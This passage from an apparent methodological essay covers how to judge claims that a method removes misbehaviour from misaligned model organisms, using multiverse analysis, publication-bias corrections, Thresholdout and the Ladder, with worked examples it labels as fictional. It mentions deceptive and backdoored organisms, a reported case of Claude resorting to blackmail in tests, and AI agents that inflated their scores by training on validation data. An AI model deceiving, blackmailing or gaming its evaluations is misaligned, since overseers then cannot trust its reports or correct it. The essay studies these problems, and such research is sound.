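Deception was already common before fine-tuning, so this formula enlarges its shifts considerably. Gemma-4-31B's deception rate rose by about 12 percentage points, but its shift on the EMERGE scale is 0.425. Ministral-3-14B has the largest deception shift of the eight models on this scale but only the third largest in percentage points. Domingues and colleagues report the shifts on both scales.

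EMERGE averages the results of two judges from different companies. The judges agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.80, but their agreement with a human annotator was only about 0.6. For deception, it was 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Part of this gap arose because the human-labelled sample deliberately included many difficult answers. Still, two judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Each fine-tuned model was also trained with only one seed, and the published intervals do not include variation between training runs.

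### Reporting a range instead of a single figure

A multiverse analysis repeats an analysis under every combination of reasonable choices, each called a specification, and reports all the results. A specification curve plots the results in order of size and marks which choices produced each one. Both methods show how much the results vary with choices that might otherwise go unreported.

Gelman recommends something similar in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018). He would show the whole grid of relevant comparisons, and ideally combine them in a multilevel model, rather than present one preregistered comparison or correct the most extreme one for multiple testing.

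Suppose the fictional team does this with two sets of prompts, two judges and two cut-offs, which gives eight specifications. The first row is its published result, and the other rows are invented for illustration.

| Prompts | Judge | Misbehaviour if score is below | Before | After | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 30 | 90% | 4% | 86 |
| Original | A | 50 | 94% | 9% | 85 |
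| Original | B | 30 | 86% | 6% | 80 |
| Original | B | 50 | 92% | 12% | 80 |
| Longer | A | 30 | 88% | 15% | 73 |
| Longer | A | 50 | 93% | 22% | 71 |
| Longer | B | 30 | 84% | 18% | 66 |
| Longer | B | 50 | 91% | 27% | 64 |

The reduction ranges from 64 to 86 points, with a median of 76.5, and the published figure is the largest of the eight. The method clearly reduces this organism's misbehaviour under every specification, but it is less clear whether it does so enough. If a pass requires misbehaviour of 10% or less after treatment, the method passes in only three of the eight rows.

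The table also shows that the choice of prompts matters most. Switching to longer prompts lowers the average reduction by about 14 points, compared with about 6 for switching judges and about 1 for changing the cut-off. The team should therefore spend its remaining effort testing more kinds of prompt rather than refining the cut-off.

Much of this takes little extra work. A new cut-off requires only arithmetic on stored scores, and a new judge needs only the stored answers. New prompts require new answers from the model, but no new training. The team can also run the same eight specifications on an organism that has received untargeted training. If the reductions are similar under all eight, the method has no advantage over untargeted training under any of them.

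### Are all specifications equally sensible?

A natural objection is that some specifications are worse than others. A hostile critic could add bad ones until any result looked fragile, and a team could add dozens of near-duplicates of its favourite until the result looked robust. The number of possible specifications grows quickly, and Vaccaro's simulation of one experiment had 2,430.

The rescoring experiment shows that this difficulty is real. Gupta and colleagues give good reasons to prefer weighted scores. If a reader accepts them and deletes the other rows from their table, the range of 3.7% to 12.9% shrinks to a single figure, 5.9%. But OpenAI does not provide the probabilities needed to calculate weighted scores for GPT-5 mini, so deleting those rows also removes the second judge and hides the judges' disagreement without resolving it.

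The best reply is to include only specifications the team would have been willing to publish as its main analysis, and to write down the reasons for including each one before seeing the results. If the team then publishes every row, readers can apply their own judgement. In the worked table, a reader who cares only about short prompts can use the range of 80 to 86 points, and one who thinks longer prompts are more realistic can use 64 to 73.

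Some choices also change what the researchers are measuring. Two judges given the same instructions are meant to measure the same thing, so it makes sense to average their scores. But short and long prompts represent different uses of a model, and deception and abusive language are different faults. Averaging across those would hide the differences that EMERGE exposed, so researchers should report the results separately.

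The share of specifications that pass is not the probability that the method works, because the specifications reuse the same answers and the set depends on which options the team thought to include. Three passes out of eight, for example, do not mean that the method has a 37.5% chance of working.

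## Failures that are never published

Suppose the fictional team had tried only one variant and disclosed every choice of prompt, judge and threshold. Its paper would contain nothing to correct. But nine other teams might have tested the same idea on their own organisms, failed and published nothing, and nobody reading the one paper would know.

Unpublished failures create selection between studies, which is harder to correct than selection within a study because a team can report how many variants it tried but can't know how many other teams have tried its idea. Journals cause only part of the problem. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues on experiments run through one shared social science programme, whose records let them trace the unpublished ones. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies with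 null results and 60 points more likely to be written up at all, so many null results were never submitted to a journal.

### When several teams test the same idea

Ioannidis gives a formula for the probability that a claim is true when n teams each test it once and at least one reports a success:

R(1 − β^n) / (R + 1 − (1 − α)^n − Rβ^n)

R is the prior odds, β is the probability that a good method fails the test, and α is the false-pass rate. 1 − β^n is the chance that at least one of n teams passes the test with a good method, and 1 − (1 − α)^n is the chance of at least one false pass, as it was for the 40 variants.

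In the running example, R is 1/9, α is 0.05 and β is 0.1. The formula gives 67% for one team and 22% for ten. If ten teams each test the same 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, almost all of the good ideas produce at least one success, but so do about 361 of the 900 useless ones.

The 22% applies to a reader who knows that at least one of ten teams succeeded but not how the others did. Confidence rises to 56% if at least two of the teams succeed and to 91% if at least three do. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, argue more generally that replication raises confidence in a finding. They also cite a survey of 166 reported genetic associations, each studied three or more times, of which only six replicated consistently.

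These figures assume that the teams' results are independent, which is doubtful when they share a testbed. If a useless method happens to suit one public organism, all ten teams can succeed on that organism. Three successes are independent evidence only if they come from different organisms.

### Adding a term for bias

Ioannidis also models everything that turns a failure into an apparent success, such as flexible analysis and selective reporting. The term u is the share of analyses that would not have given a positive finding but that researchers nevertheless present as one. For a single team, the probability that the claim is true becomes

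((1 − β)R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR)

Confidence in the running example falls from 67% to 41% with u at 0.1, and to 24% with u at 0.3. In a later reply to critics, Ioannidis pointed out that bias also limits confidence to at most 1 − u/(R + u), however small the error rates are. For the running example with u at 0.1, that limit is 53%.

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are common but called the argument partly circular, because its model prevents any study from providing more than modest evidence.

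Their objection applies well to the narrow claim that a method reduced misbehaviour on one organism. Under a fixed u, a fall from 90% to 4% counts as no harder to manufacture than a result that barely reaches significance. The reduction was at least 64 points in all eight specifications worked through earlier. The objection is weaker for the claim that the method has general value, because a team that fails on one organism can switch to a more fragile one and report only the second result, which could show a success of any size.

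### Tools for inferring what is missing

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have several ways to infer unpublished failures from published results. Most require dozens of studies that measure the same outcome and report standard errors, which research on removal methods rarely provides. Schreiber and Goldstein found that researchers had validated existing mitigations on at most two models. Studies also use different scales, many standard errors are missing or account only for the sampling of prompts, and the reported effects are often very large.

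A **funnel plot** shows each study's estimated effect against its standard error. Small studies should scatter widely around the average and large ones should lie close to it, which forms a symmetrical funnel. If teams shelve small studies with weak results, one side of the wide end is empty. Small studies then seem to show larger effects than large ones, a pattern analysts can test for with methods such as Egger's regression.

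The pattern can arise without publication bias. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) gives the example of an effective but expensive treatment that researchers can only afford to test in small trials. Removal studies have a similar complication, since the backdoors in "Sleeper Agents" were easiest to remove from the smallest models, which are also the cheapest to study. If every study tests one organism on a few hundred prompts, the standard errors are nearly identical, so a funnel plot can't show whether results vary with precision.

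**P-curve** analysis looks only at how the significant p-values, those below 0.05, are distributed, so missing non-significant results don't affect it. If there is no real effect, these p-values are spread evenly, with as many between 0.04 and 0.05 as between 0 and 0.01. Real effects produce a cluster near zero, while a cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached significance.

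A p-curve of results as large as the fictional team's would always indicate a real effect. Like the corrections for multiple tests, it would give no information about untested organisms.

**Selection models** estimate how a study's chance of publication depends on its results. The version developed by the statistician Larry Hedges assumes that this chance jumps when a result becomes statistically significant, and that true effects follow a normal distribution. It then estimates the size of the jump and the average effect together, giving extra weight to the kinds of result that are rarely published. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy showed how to estimate the chance of publication by comparing either original studies with systematic replications or precise studies with imprecise ones.

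Selection models need far more studies than alignment research has on any one method. *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) fitted a selection model across several disciplines and accepted only meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones) with at least 40 results. These models also assume that publication depends on statistical significance, which is wrong for claims that a method removes misbehaviour. A cut in misbehaviour from 90% to 60% is highly significant but still hard to present as a fix, so publication probably depends on how close the final rate is to zero.

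**Worst-case analysis.** Mathur and VanderWeele avoid estimating the filter. They call a result affirmative if it is significant and in the hoped-for direction, and ask how the average would change if affirmative results were η times as likely to be published as the rest. The correction counts each non-affirmative result η times:

(η·S_N + S_A) / (η·W_N + W_A)

Each result has a weight, which is larger for more precise studies. S is the weighted sum of the results and W is the sum of the weights, each calculated separately for the affirmative (A) and non-affirmative (N) studies. As η grows, the influence of the affirmative studies shrinks toward zero, so the worst case is the weighted average of the non-affirmative ones.

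In their reanalysis of 75 studies on violent video games and aggression, the correlation fell from 0.15 to 0.08 in the worst case, so no amount of this kind of bias could account for all of it. In Mathur's reanalysis of a class of cancer drugs, the drugs seemed to reduce the risk of progression or death by 18%, but the benefit disappeared in the worst case.

This method works with few studies, but at least one of them must be not affirmative. Papers that introduce a removal method almost always report that it worked, so the best source of unfavourable results may be other teams' papers that use the method as a baseline. For example, the paper by He and colleagues reports that plain reinforcement learning failed on their Qwen3-4B organism. A team has little reason to overstate how well a rival method works, but it may also put less effort into tuning it, so these results can be too pessimistic.

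### How many hidden failures would overturn the claim?

Even with a single published study, it is useful to ask how many unpublished failures it would take to change the conclusion. If that number is larger than anyone could plausibly have hidden, the claim is safe from this kind of bias.

In the running example, each success on a new organism multiplies the odds that the method works by 18 (0.9 ÷ 0.05), and each failure multiplies them by about 0.105 (0.1 ÷ 0.95).

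| Published successes on different organisms | Confidence with no hidden failures | Hidden failures that push it below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1 |
| 2 | 97% | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 3 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 6 |

One unpublished failure would reduce confidence in the fictional team's method from 67% to 17%, even if the team had tried only one variant. This calculation assumes that every failure was a fair test of the method. If other teams often implement a good method incorrectly, so that it passes only 60% of the time, each failure instead multiplies the odds that the method works by 0.42, and it takes more failures to discredit a well-supported claim.

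A related calculation, the fail-safe number, concerns the size of an effect. If k published results have an average effect of d, the number of hidden results with zero effect that would pull the average down to a threshold c is

k(d − c) / c

The team has a single result, a reduction of 86 points. It would take 3.3 hidden failures, each with a reduction of zero, to lower the average to the threshold of 20 points, so four would bring it below the threshold.

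Whether four failed attempts could have gone unpublished depends mostly on how much time and compute each one takes. Chen and colleagues' agents needed about 30 minutes on one GPU for each method they tried. When a model organism is public and a test takes an afternoon, it is easy to believe that four attempts around the world were abandoned. That many abandoned attempts to retrain a company's largest model would be much less likely, and more people would know about them.

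### Discounts measured in other fields

Other fields have measured how much published results shrink when somebody checks them.

The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies. Chauhan reports that about 36% replicated. The average effect in the new studies was about half the original. Chauhan also cites a team that could reproduce only 11 of 53 landmark studies in early-stage cancer research.

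Publication bias is probably not the whole explanation. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* applied the worst-case correction to 13 psychology meta-analyses that had found larger effects than multi-laboratory replications. The correction cut the average effect from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but in most of the 13 cases it did not eliminate the difference.

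**Finance.** McLean and Pontiff tracked 97 published predictors of stock returns after the original samples ended. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) reports that returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication, and about 50% lower after publication. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) puts the decline over the whole period after the original sample at 42%.

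Selection bias explains less than half of that decline. Selection favors lucky results, and the luck should disappear as soon as the original data end, so the 26% is roughly the most that selection can explain. The later decline reflects real changes in the market, which happen partly because investors read the papers and trade on them. The 26% is uncertain, with a standard error of around 10 points.

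Chen and Zimmermann get a more precise figure from the shrinkage formula used earlier for the best of 40 variants. The standard deviation of true returns across predictors is about three standard errors, so 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of a result should carry over. Three separate analyses estimate the bias at 10 to 15% of the original returns. But Chen and Zimmermann warn that results in this area of finance may be unusually reliable, because everyone uses the same data and simple, standard methods. Attempts to predict the return of the whole stock market have held up much worse.

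**Political science.** *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used a language model to classify the findings in 101,475 articles from 156 journals. Among the articles with statistical results, 94% reported a significant finding in the abstract and 1.7% reported only null results. Among preregistered studies, 6.3% reported only null results.

To judge how many null results were missing, they assumed that 75% of the hypotheses researchers test are true and that a test detects a true effect 25% of the time. On those assumptions, 80% of tests should come out null. If each study runs five independent tests, about a third of studies should find nothing significant. The published record fits these assumptions only if such a study has a 3.8% chance of appearing with a null result in its abstract. Across a range of assumptions, significant results were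 10 to 100 times as likely as null ones to enter the record.

Mathur and VanderWeele's estimate is far lower. In 58 meta-analyses, mostly from medicine, psychology and a general science journal, affirmative results were on average only 1.17 times as likely to be published as the rest, and the 95th percentile was about 3.5. The two studies differ in both subject and material. Briggs and colleagues looked at abstracts, where authors choose what to emphasise. Meta-analysts also collect results from secondary analyses and supplements, and Mathur and VanderWeele found preliminary evidence that this was why they saw so little bias. A reader who knows a removal method only from its abstract should therefore discount its results more than one who has read the appendix.

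### Do these figures apply to removal claims?

Alignment research probably has a similar bias. Authors generally prefer to write up successes, and *Reproducibility* (2025) asserts that AI researchers seldom publish negative results, which take a lot of work to write up and attract few citations.

There are also reasons not to copy the numbers. Much of psychology studies small effects in noisy data, where luck can easily produce a significant result. A removal study has little noise from prompts but possibly a great deal from the choice of organism. Published weights and code also make a removal result much easier to reproduce than a psychology result, as long as the organism stays the same.

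The pattern from finance is a closer match. Chen and Zimmermann reran published predictors on the original data, and on average the results were as strong as in the original papers. The results weakened on new data. A removal result should likewise reproduce well on its own public organism and weaken on new ones. The size of the decline in finance may not carry over, because next year's stock market probably resembles this year's more than one organism resembles another.

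As a rough check, discounts of 10% and 50% would shrink the team's 86-point reduction to 77 and 43 points. The earlier shrinkage estimate of 50 points falls inside that range. Applying both corrections would count some of the same bias twice, because the shrinkage estimate already allows for the 40 variants, and replications measure the combined effect of hidden studies, discarded variants and flexible analysis.

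### What is known about unpublished safety work

Direct measurements are scarce. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers as a pilot for a larger study. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team test of its central claim (95% confidence interval 0 to 28%). In a separate audit of eight influential papers, all scored zero for full reporting.

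The score behind that zero combined reporting failures with disclosing conflicts of interest and keeping secure records, so some of the papers may still have mentioned failures. The eight papers were not a random sample, and one person did most of the coding. They were well-known papers on subjects such as training from human feedback and red-teaming, not tests of removal methods.

For work inside AI companies, the evidence consists mainly of what staff and journalists have said. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects these accounts:

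- **OpenAI.** Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work relevant to existential risk is published, but acknowledged being possibly atypical. Steven Adler, another former employee, described pushback against publishing research that drew attention to such risks.
- **Google DeepMind.** The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The report was not specifically about safety research.
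- **Anthropic.** Two unnamed researchers said that the company leans towards publishing safety work but does not publish everything, partly because writing it up takes time.

These accounts make it very likely that companies hold unpublished safety research, but no source shows how much of it consists of failed remedies. Much of it may be unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time or results too incremental for a paper. The post also speculates that companies may keep successful techniques to themselves for commercial advantage. If they do, the published record is missing successes as well as failures, and it could understate how well the best methods work.

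Franco and colleagues had a list of every study that began, including those that never led to a paper. In alignment research, Chen and colleagues' 1,601 attempts form such a list for one project, but no comparable list covers the work of separate teams.

### Rewards for alarm and rewards for fixes

In most fields, a positive result is one that finds an effect. Alignment research has two attractive kinds of result: a model that behaves alarmingly and a method that stops the behaviour. Failed attempts to produce misbehaviour are harder to turn into papers, and so are methods that help only a little.

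Companies may have more incentive to publish fixes than alarming demonstrations. A former OpenAI policy researcher told the post's author that publishing a problem was much harder without a solution. A commenter on the post complained that newspapers had vilified Anthropic's Claude after the company reported that the model had resorted to blackmail in tests, and saw this as punishment for openness. Independent researchers have no product to protect, so a striking demonstration may benefit them more. These points rest on anecdote and inference, and nobody has measured either effect.

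If published work favors successful fixes, remedies will appear better at removing misalignment than they are. If it also favors striking demonstrations, the model organisms available for testing those remedies may be ones that misbehave dramatically, and these may be easier or harder to repair than typical ones.

Competition can also lead teams to publish failures. Ioannidis describes the Proteus phenomenon, in which extreme claims and extreme refutations follow each other quickly. A negative result that nobody would have published on its own becomes attractive to publish once another team has claimed a success. Teams therefore have a reason to publish the failures of a famous removal method. If several teams have tested it on new model organisms and none has reported a failure, that is modest evidence in its favour. For an obscure method, the absence of published failures is very little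 evidence.

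## Reusing a test without overfitting to it

Even if every team published every failure, the teams would still share a few testbeds, and each would plan its next method after seeing how earlier ones scored. The usual corrections for multiple comparisons don't work under this adaptive reuse. Statisticians and computer scientists have found ways to reuse a test safely, but these require more independent samples and more secrecy than misalignment testbeds usually offer.

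### How scores give away the answers

Someone who knows nothing about a subject takes a test of 100 yes-or-no questions with a hidden answer key. They fill in 100 answer sheets at random and learn only each sheet's total score. By luck, almost half of the sheets score above 50. The guesser keeps those sheets and, for each question, picks the most common answer among them. The kept sheets average about 54 correct answers, and the majority vote combines their small advantages. The resulting sheet has about 72 correct answers, but the guesser would still get only about half of any new questions right.

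A Bonferroni correction doesn't detect this overfitting. The probability of getting 72 or more by pure guessing is below 1 in 100,000, so the result stays highly significant even after that probability is multiplied by 101, the number of tests. The correction fails because the last answer sheet depends on the scores of the first 100.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, call this trick a boosting attack and use it to test the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. An honest team can do this by accident. Suppose it tries 100 small changes to a removal method, none of which has any general effect. It keeps the changes that seemed to help slightly on its 200 prompts and combines them. If their effects add up, the combined method will look good on those prompts but do nothing on others, even though nobody trained on the prompts. Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*,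 describe a similar case in which a scientist tests many weak hypotheses, sees them all fail, and combines them into a strong one that passes.

### How many samples different kinds of question need

Suppose researchers want to estimate k averages, such as the misbehaviour rates of k methods, each to within a tolerance τ. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) examines how the number of samples needed grows with k.

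| How researchers choose the questions | What they see | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | Exact averages | Grows with log k |
| Each chosen after earlier answers | Exact averages | Grows with k |
| Each chosen after earlier answers | Averages with added noise | Grows with about √k |

Going from 100 questions to 10,000 therefore doubles the required sample size if the questions are fixed. If they are adaptive, the required size grows 100-fold with exact answers and about 10-fold with noisy ones, ignoring a smaller logarithmic factor. Up to a constant, the required size is (log k)/τ² for fixed questions and √k·(log k)^(3/2)/τ^(5/2) for adaptive questions with noisy answers.

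Noise helps because it hides accidental features of the sample. In the answer-sheet example, adding random noise with a standard deviation of ten points to every score would cut the guesser's final result from about 72 to about 60. The method comes from differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about a database without exposing anyone in it. The noise ensures that replacing any one item in the data barely changes the probability of any answer. The researcher can then learn only patterns that run through the whole sample, which probably hold in the population too.

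The √k rate leaves little room for improvement. Some methods need far fewer samples, but their running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions from n samples.

Working in batches helps a lot, however. If researchers ask the k questions in r rounds and look at the results only between rounds, a suitable algorithm needs on the order of r·(log k)/τ² samples. A team that tests 40 variants in two planned batches therefore has a much smaller overfitting problem than one that revises its method after every score.

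### Thresholdout, line by line

In their paper on reusable holdouts, Dwork and colleagues present an algorithm called Thresholdout. Researchers can study a training set freely but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. Its other inputs are a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. It works as follows:

1. The algorithm adds random noise to T.
2. When a question arrives, it checks the budget. If nothing is left, it stops answering.
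3. It calculates the answer on the training set and on the holdout.
4. It adds a fresh draw of noise to the threshold and compares the result with the gap between the two answers.
5. If the gap is no larger than the noisy threshold, it returns the training answer.
6. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout answer with noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

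Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points and the noise is small. One variant of a removal method leaves 4% misbehaviour on the training prompts and 5% on the holdout. The team sees the 4% it already knew and learns only that the two sets roughly agree. Another variant leaves 2% on the training prompts and 11% on the holdout. The team sees a figure near 11%, and its budget falls by one.

A question uses up the budget only if the team has overfitted on it. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

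Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on synthetic data with 10,000 attributes and 10,000 points each for training and holdout. They assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in the training and holdout sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training-set correlations. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, but it was only about 50% accurate on fresh data. The analyst had used the holdout only to screen attributes and score the final classifier.

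With Thresholdout, the holdout gave a valid estimate to within the threshold of 4 points. The protection did not hide real effects either, since the analyst still found a good classifier in another version of the experiment where 20 attributes carried information about the label.

The proven guarantee requires a very large holdout set, though. For 100 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of ten, the formula in the proof requires about 14 million samples. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those settings for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones.

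Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) found in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that such worst-case guarantees often fail to beat sample splitting, where the data is divided into k parts and each part is used once. The noisy methods do better only when both the dataset and the number of rounds are large. Their alternative, Guess and Check, lets the researcher propose an estimate and a margin of error by any method, then checks the proposal on a holdout. A failed check widens the margins on later answers. In their experiments, this gave much tighter margins than the worst-case guarantees. A team with ten organisms would still do best to use each one sparingly.

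### Revealing less: the Ladder and pass-or-fail answers

A competition leaderboard only has to be accurate about the best entry so far, which is an easier problem than the one Thresholdout addresses. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism takes advantage of this. It compares each new entry's score with the competitor's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the competitor learns nothing from small fluctuations.

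With k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Under a boosting attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows as √(k/n), which is far worse for large k. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √(log k / n), even if competitors fix every entry in advance.

They tried a version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. Using it barely changed the rankings. However, the Ladder's guarantee assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of samples must grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams that share a testbed and read one another's papers are in a similar position to one competitor with many accounts.

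*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) studies a version of the Ladder that reveals even less, only whether the new model beats the old best. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 test items, the guaranteed margin of error is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With the fictional team's 200 prompts, the same formula gives about 12 and 23 points. With ten organisms as the test items, even the first margin is 53 points, which is too wide to be useful.

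Nakkiran and Błasiok's Generic Holdout tells researchers only whether a claim passed or failed. Suppose a false claim passes with probability at most p, and a team submits up to s claims and stops after k passes. The chance of any false pass is then at most

s^k · p

If the team tests up to 40 variants and stops at the first pass, the bound is 40p, the same as the Bonferroni bound for a list fixed in advance. Until then every answer is "fail", which tells the team nothing it could use to fit later variants to quirks of the holdout, so its sequence of submissions is effectively fixed. Giving only pass-or-fail answers and stopping at the first pass therefore removes the extra penalty for adaptivity, though the team still has 40 chances to pass by luck. If the team continues until the third pass, the factor rises from 40 to 64,000.

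### Plenty of prompts, too few organisms

All these guarantees assume many independent samples from a stable population. Prompts nearly meet this requirement, since a language model can write thousands of them. But for a claim about new organisms, each organism counts as only one sample.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how many organisms researchers would need. It limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from the true average, whatever the results look like. For k methods fixed in advance, the chance that any estimated success rate is off by more than ε is at most

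2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(2k / 0.05) / (2ε²)

With a margin of 10 points, n is about 184 for one method, 369 for the fictional team's 40 variants, and 415 for 100 methods. It grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of k. If researchers chose the 100 methods adaptively and used a fresh set of organisms for each, they would need about 41,500 organisms.

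Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. For a single method, the usual normal approximation requires at most 96 organisms, but almost no study has that many. Even the 104 fine-tuned models behind EMERGE came from only eight base models.

Researchers also keep building organisms from newer base models and with new recipes, so a sample of this year's organisms may not represent next year's.

Thresholdout and the Ladder also depend on a gatekeeper who controls every query to the holdout. Nobody can do this once an organism's weights are public, because anyone who downloads it can test it as often as they like, read its answers and get exact scores. Keeping some prompts secret protects claims about how a method performs on new prompts for that organism, but the method can still overfit to the organism itself.

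### The case that overfitting is rare

These are worst-case results, and researchers are not usually trying to fool their own tests. The best argument against a heavy discount for reuse is that machine learning researchers reused the same benchmarks for years, and others who checked found much less overfitting than the theory allowed.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedures as closely as they could and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Classifiers' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

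The drop could have come from overfitting to the old test, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, or sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error is at most about one point. Overfitting should have lowered the scores of recent models most, because they came after more years of tuning on the same test, but those models lost the least accuracy. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Their argument could miss overfitting that inflated every model's score equally, but it is good evidence that progress on the old tests was real.

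Kaggle competitions provide a broader check, because organisers rank the final entries on data for which competitors have never received scores. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse causes overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues later compared public and final scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, as Bertran and colleagues recount. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) adds that the final test sets came from the same distribution as the public ones, so differences in difficulty could not distort the comparison the way they had for ImageNet.

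Researchers have suggested several reasons for these results. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that one is how similar competing models are. If two models give the same answer to most questions, luck can affect the gap between their scores only through the few where they differ. Suppose two variants of a removal method each leave a model misbehaving on 8% of prompts. On a 200-prompt test, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.7 points if the two models' errors are independent, but only about 1 point if the models disagree on 2% of prompts. Variants of one method are often this similar, so the winner's curse from the choice of prompts may be smaller than the number of variants suggests.

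Blum and Hardt offer another explanation. Researchers who use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder, even if they see exact scores.

### Newer evidence

Those studies predate current language models, but recent experiments suggest a similar conclusion. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. For each model, they tried 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, and chose the best using either a separate validation set or the test set itself.

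Choosing on the test set always raised the average score, but usually not by much. The gain was 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a much smaller language dataset. In 35 of 40 cases, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model had this advantage, the top-ranked model stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

Comparisons were much less reliable when one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not. In that case, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival. Papers on removal methods can easily make the same kind of comparison, because a team may try dozens of versions of its own method and run each competing method once with default settings. The ranking is then suspect even if the absolute inflation is small. Fregonara and colleagues also acknowledge that random search is a mild form of reuse, because it chooses each combination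 of settings without using the earlier results.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for cases where long searches on validation data had led to settings that did worse on new data. Most of the searches (about 60%) showed no such overtuning, but the rest showed some.

Bertran and colleagues tested adaptive reuse with AI agents that chose each experiment after seeing the last result. On eight datasets, the agents ran up to several hundred experiments each and showed no sign of overfitting when they saw only scores. One-bit answers worked as well as exact ones. The team argues that this is because good strategies are simple. A fresh agent given only a 32-token description of a strategy, without access to the validation data, matched the original result in 38 of 41 cases.

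The results changed when the team gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Some of these tests also used small validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. Short descriptions did not reproduce these gains. Using this failure as a test for overfitting, the team identified all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged only 6 of the other 64.

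Alignment researchers could borrow this check by giving another team a two-sentence description of a removal method and asking it to rebuild the method without seeing the test prompts. If the second team's version fails, the original may have depended on details fitted to those prompts. The second team would also have to use a different organism to test whether the method works only on the original one.

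### What misalignment testbeds share with those benchmarks

| Feature | ImageNet and Kaggle | Typical misalignment testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | Thousands of items | Eight to a few hundred prompts, often one organism |
| Possible answers | Up to 1,000 categories on ImageNet | Often just aligned or misaligned |
| Similarity of candidates | High | High among variants of one method |
| Check on fresh data | Built into Kaggle, done later for ImageNet | Uncommon |
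| Main conclusion | One model is better than another | The misbehaviour is gone, or nearly so |

The size of the test matters most, because the effect of luck shrinks only as the number of items grows. The number of possible answers also matters. Bertran and colleagues cite work by Feldman and colleagues showing that overfitting through reuse is harder when there are many categories, because a score then reveals less about each answer. A verdict of aligned or misaligned has only two categories, so it lacks this protection.

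The ImageNet studies also suggest that rankings are more trustworthy than absolute scores. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on the new images, but the model remained near the top of the ranking. If a removal method's misbehaviour rate rose by a similar amount, from 4% to 15%, the method might still be the best available, but it would no longer pass a test that allowed at most 10%.

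The biggest difference is what researchers hope to generalise to. The new ImageNet and Kaggle tests contained fresh items of the same kind, which is like giving the same organism fresh prompts. The history of these benchmarks is a good reason to discount claims about such prompts only slightly, so around 8% is still a reasonable estimate of the fictional team's rate on them. But none of these studies replaced the equivalent of the organism, so they give little reassurance that a method will work on a new one.

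### Private, retired and newly built organisms

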